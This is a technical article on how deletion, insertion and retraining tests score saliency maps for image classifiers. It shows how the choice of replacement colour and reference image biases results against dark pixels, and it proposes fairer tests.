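A deletion test replaces the pixels one after another, starting with the one the map ranks as most important. If the map is good, the class score should fall quickly. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the result as a sum over all d steps:

Deletion = Σᵢ f(image with its i highest-ranked pixels replaced)

A lower sum is better. An insertion test instead starts from an image filled with the replacement colour and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher sum is better.

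In the four-pixel example, the image (0, 0, 1, 1) scores 2. The effect of replacing one pixel depends on the replacement colour:

| Replacement colour | Effect of replacing a black pixel | Effect of replacing a white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | +1 |
| White | −1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Replacing the two black pixels with black leaves the score unchanged, so they look like pixels that the classifier ignores. The test shows that the score depends on these pixels only when they are replaced with one of the other two colours.

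The test also uses only how a map ranks the pixels. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, −1, −1) and the bounded-pixel rule gives (1, 1, 0, 0). Both rank the black pixels above the white ones, so they get the same deletion score with any replacement colour, although only the bounded-pixel rule gives the black pixels credit.

The choice of colour can also reverse the result. The contrast score (x₃ + x₄) − (x₁ + x₂) depends equally on the dark and bright halves of the image, and it is also 2 for (0, 0, 1, 1). The table shows the score after each of the four deletions, with the sum in brackets.

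| Replacement colour | White pixels first | Black pixels first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 0, 0, 0 (1) | 2, 2, 1, 0 (5) |
| White | 2, 2, 1, 0 (5) | 1, 0, 0, 0 (1) |
| Mid-grey | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 (3) | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 (3) |

A tester who paints pixels black would conclude that the white pixels matter most, and one who paints them white would conclude that the black pixels do. Insertion has the same problem if it starts from a black image, because that image already contains every black pixel.

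These numbers follow a general rule for linear scores. Replacing pixel i with the value rᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. This is also the pixel's attribution under integrated gradients with r as the reference image. To get the lowest possible sum, the tester must replace the pixels in order of how much each lowers the score, largest first, and integrated gradients ranks them in that order. Integrated gradients therefore gets the best possible result when its reference is the replacement colour, and both the test and the map assign zero to any pixel that already has that colour.

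### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters in real networks. They computed 14,000 explanations for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and scored them with eleven replacements. Some were single colours, such as zero or the dataset's average. Others were noise, shuffled pixels, or versions of the image with its spatial frequencies scrambled. They scored another 6,000 explanations, for a vision transformer, with nine replacements.

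On both networks, the ranking of attribution methods under deletion changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, so someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet50, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any in the training data. This was measured by how far the network's internal response to an image was from its response to the nearest training image. A map could score well on these images mainly by making them look normal in as few steps as possible.

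Another group had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable ranking. Picard and colleagues found that this ranking still depended on the replacement. The contrast score shows why subtraction may not help. With black as the replacement, the white-first order scores 7 for insertion and 1 for deletion, a difference of 6, while the black-first order scores 3 and 5, a difference of −2. With white as the replacement, the two orders swap differences, which reverses their ranking.

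The problem also provably exists for linear models. If the tester replaces pixels with zero, the best methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference, and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how far the score falls. This is the rule above with r = 0.

Their second proof concerns a tester who adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal, but the sign appears to be wrong. The noise brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average, so the score changes by an average of +0.5 × wᵢ. Starting with the most negative weight therefore lowers the score fastest, but the gradient's ranking starts with the most positive. For the contrast score, the gradient's order gives an expected sum of 10 and the reverse order gives 6. The proof would work for noise that darkens pixels. Their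 broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights and no longer on the pixel values.

### A replacement designed for each network

A network may not treat an image as empty even if it looks empty to a person. When Picard and colleagues fed eight of the replacement images to a ResNet50, it assigned a class to most of them with high confidence.

The replacement for the removed pixels should take away information without producing images too far from the training data. None of the standard replacements did both well. Filling the gap with a plausible background from an image generator doesn't solve the problem either. For example, suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the map correctly ranks the snow first, the generator replaces snow with more snow, and the score stays high even though the snow mattered. Painting black skin black has the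 same flaw, because the replacement looks too much like what it replaced.

Their own replacement is an image computed separately for each network. A program adjusts the image until the values entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the class scores come almost entirely from that layer's bias terms. To keep the image fairly natural, the program holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and changes only how the frequencies line up.

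This replacement balanced the two aims better than the standard ones did. That doesn't show that it ranks attribution methods correctly, which would require cases where the right answer is known. It can still match a pixel's colour by chance, but because its own colour varies across the image, it would not miss every black pixel at once.

### References that match the replacement

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used deletion to compare reference images for integrated gradients. It took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either an average value or a blurred copy of the photograph, and recorded how much of the original class score remained. A random ranking was the control.

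References drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred reference did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. The linear rule would predict this, since the reference and the replacement were then the same image. The article raises the question of whether a noise reference would improve if the test replaced pixels with noise.

Replacing pixels with an average value or blurring them changes at least some black pixels, so these tests are fairer to dark objects than painting pixels black. However, an average value would barely change a mid-grey feather, and blurring would leave the centre of a large black object almost black. A network can also often infer a deleted pixel's value from its neighbours, because neighbouring pixels are similar.

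To deal with that last problem, the article also removed a whole box around the centre of each map's attribution. All the references then performed about equally, and only slightly better than random noise. The article suggests this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph, where even a random map's attribution is centred.

### A map that looks right

It might seem easier to look at the map and check whether it highlights the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how this can fail, using an altered version of the MNIST digits. The top left corner of each image contains a patch whose brightness gives away the answer:

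patch value = 255 × digit / 9

A network trained on these images was right more than 99% of the time. The article compared two maps for it. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a map that neatly traced the digit, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, although most people would prefer the edge detector's map.

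The same dataset also provides a good example of dark evidence, because the formula gives the digit 0 a patch value of 0, which is black. With a black reference, integrated gradients must give that corner no credit, even if the network uses it to recognise the 0. A deletion test that paints the corner black would not expose the mistake, because it leaves the image of the 0 unchanged. On an image of a 9, the same test would change the patch to the code for a 0.

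In a second altered version, noise scattered over the whole image encodes the digit, so the maps of an accurate network and an untrained one both look like noise. Under the randomisation check, a map should change when the network's weights are made random. A tester would therefore wrongly reject the method for failing the check.

### Retraining the network

Deletion creates images unlike those the network saw in training, so the score may fall only because the image is unfamiliar. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR that avoids this problem. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how much accuracy falls.

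*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a test that removes the highlighted features and retrains the network can make an accurate map look wrong. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. An accurate map highlights the first, but after its removal the retrained network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, as if the first had not mattered to the original network.

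Retraining doesn't remove the blind value either. Brocki and Chung's classifier detected black squares. If a map correctly ranked a square's pixels first and the tester removed them by painting them black, the square would remain. The new network could learn to detect it, and the correct map would score poorly.

### Scores for integrated gradients, IDGI and ERIG

The published scores for the alternative rules come mostly from tests like these. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced ERIG, compared the methods on several networks, using a black reference for all those that need one. These are its results for ResNet101:

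| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 |

The order of the methods depends on the test. IDGI beats integrated gradients on insertion and deletion but loses on overlap, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. On a further test, which restores pixels to a blurred photograph and tracks accuracy, integrated gradients came first with 0.684, ahead of ERIG (0.661) and IDGI (0.657).

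The low overlap for IDGI may be due more to how overlap was measured than to the map itself. The ERIG paper scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, highlighted the pixels above a threshold, and averaged the overlap over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. It also reports that IDGI assigns much of the attribution to a few isolated, extremely large values. If an object covers 1,000 pixels, one with an attribution of 100 and the rest with 1, scaling reduces the rest to 0.01. Only one pixel then passes the lowest threshold, so the overlap is 0.001. With a threshold just below 0.01, the same map would overlap perfectly.

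Yang and colleagues, who designed IDGI, chose the best threshold for each image and got the opposite result. On ResNet101V2, a similar network, IDGI had an F1 score of 0.730 and integrated gradients had 0.675. F1 penalises both missing parts of the object and highlighting the background.

Overlap with the object is a doubtful measure of a map's accuracy, because a network may rely on the background. *Playing the Network Backward* gives a recent example with relevance propagation on a vision transformer. Changing the settings to improve localisation raised the score for attribution inside the object from 0.509 to 0.711 but worsened the map's result on a deletion test.

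Yang and colleagues ran their insertion test by starting from a black image and restoring 5% of the pixels at a time. IDGI scored higher than integrated gradients on all eleven networks, for example 0.459 compared with 0.377 on ResNet101V2. But restoring a black pixel to a black image changes nothing, so the whole improvement must come from the order in which IDGI ranked the other pixels.

A method that correctly credits black pixels is at a disadvantage in this test. If a map ranked the killer whale's black skin first and the skin covered 20% of the photograph, the first four of the twenty steps would leave the image black and the score unchanged. The plain gradient, which is not blind to any pixel value, scored only 0.248 on the same network. That low score is probably due partly to speckle and partly to this disadvantage, but the published average is not enough to separate the two effects.

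The ERIG paper also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds built from separate parts. Software can leave a part out of the scene instead of painting over it, so removing a black beak reveals whatever is behind it. One test compares how much credit a method gives each part with how far the model's score falls when that part is missing. A result of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement in rank. On a ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 0.590, IDGI 0.615 and ERIG 0.608, so all three were only a little better than chance. This is closer to the right kind of test, but the scores average over parts of every colour instead of isolating the dark ones.

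### Dark and bright evidence in the same image

None of these scores separates dark pixels from bright ones. A test that did would need images built so that dark and bright pixels both matter and differ only in colour.

The tester could paste two mid-grey patches onto every photograph, at random positions. In half of the photographs, one patch would contain a black square and the other a white square of the same size. In the rest, only one patch would contain a square, which would be black or white equally often. The network would have to learn which photographs contain both squares. If it ignored either colour, it could get at most 75% right, so accuracy above that would show that it uses both.

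The tester can then fill in one square with the grey around it, record how far the score falls, and repeat the test on the original image with the other square. The training images contained empty grey patches, so the edited images still resemble them. The two falls measure the true effect of each square, and a fair method should divide the credit between the squares in roughly the same proportion. Filling in only the middle of a square would show whether the network uses the whole area or just its edges, which Brocki and Chung's experiment did not settle.

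The score (1 − x₁) × x₂ is a simple model of this task, with x₁ for the black square and x₂ for the white one. The image (0, 1) scores 1, and turning either pixel mid-grey lowers the score to 0.5, so the two matter equally. The methods divide the credit as follows:

| Method | Black pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey reference | 0.375 | 0.375 |
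| IDGI, black reference | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| ERIG, black reference, τ = 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 1 | 1 |

A map that gave every pixel the same credit would also produce an even division, so the images need a control, such as a third square that appears equally often in both classes and so carries no information. ERIG might do badly here, since it gives some credit even to pixels with a gradient of zero. The test also needs a version with mid-grey squares on darker or lighter patches. Otherwise a method with a mid-grey reference would pass even though it cannot give credit to mid-grey pixels.

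### Photographs and their negatives

A second test could invert ordinary photographs by replacing every pixel value x with 1 − x, which makes dark objects bright without changing their shapes. The original network was not trained on negatives, so the test also needs a second network that was.

One option is to train a new network on the negatives. It may learn different features, which is useful for finding out whether training itself favours bright evidence. To test the attribution method alone, the tester can convert the original network, as Kindermans and colleagues did for shifted pixel values. If a unit in the first layer has weights w and bias b, the new unit has weights −w and bias b + Σw, because

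−w·(1 − x) + b + Σw = w·x + b

The converted network gives each negative the same score that the original network gave the photograph. For this to hold in the many convolutional networks that surround the image with a border of zeros, those zeros would have to become ones. Apart from the reversed sign of a plain gradient, any difference between the two maps must then come from the attribution method.

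A black reference for the negative corresponds to a white reference for the original photograph, so integrated gradients with a black reference fails this test whenever the photograph's black-reference and white-reference maps differ. A mid-grey reference passes because inversion leaves mid-grey unchanged, so this test also would not reveal that mid-grey pixels get zero attribution.

Deletion tests on real photographs would also be more useful if testers reported results for dark, medium and bright pixels separately. They could rank the pixels within each group, remove the top 10%, and repeat the test with black, white, mid-grey and noise as replacements. Results for dark pixels would count only when the replacement visibly changes them. Among purely black pixels, integrated gradients with a black reference should do no better than a random order, because it gives them all the same score.
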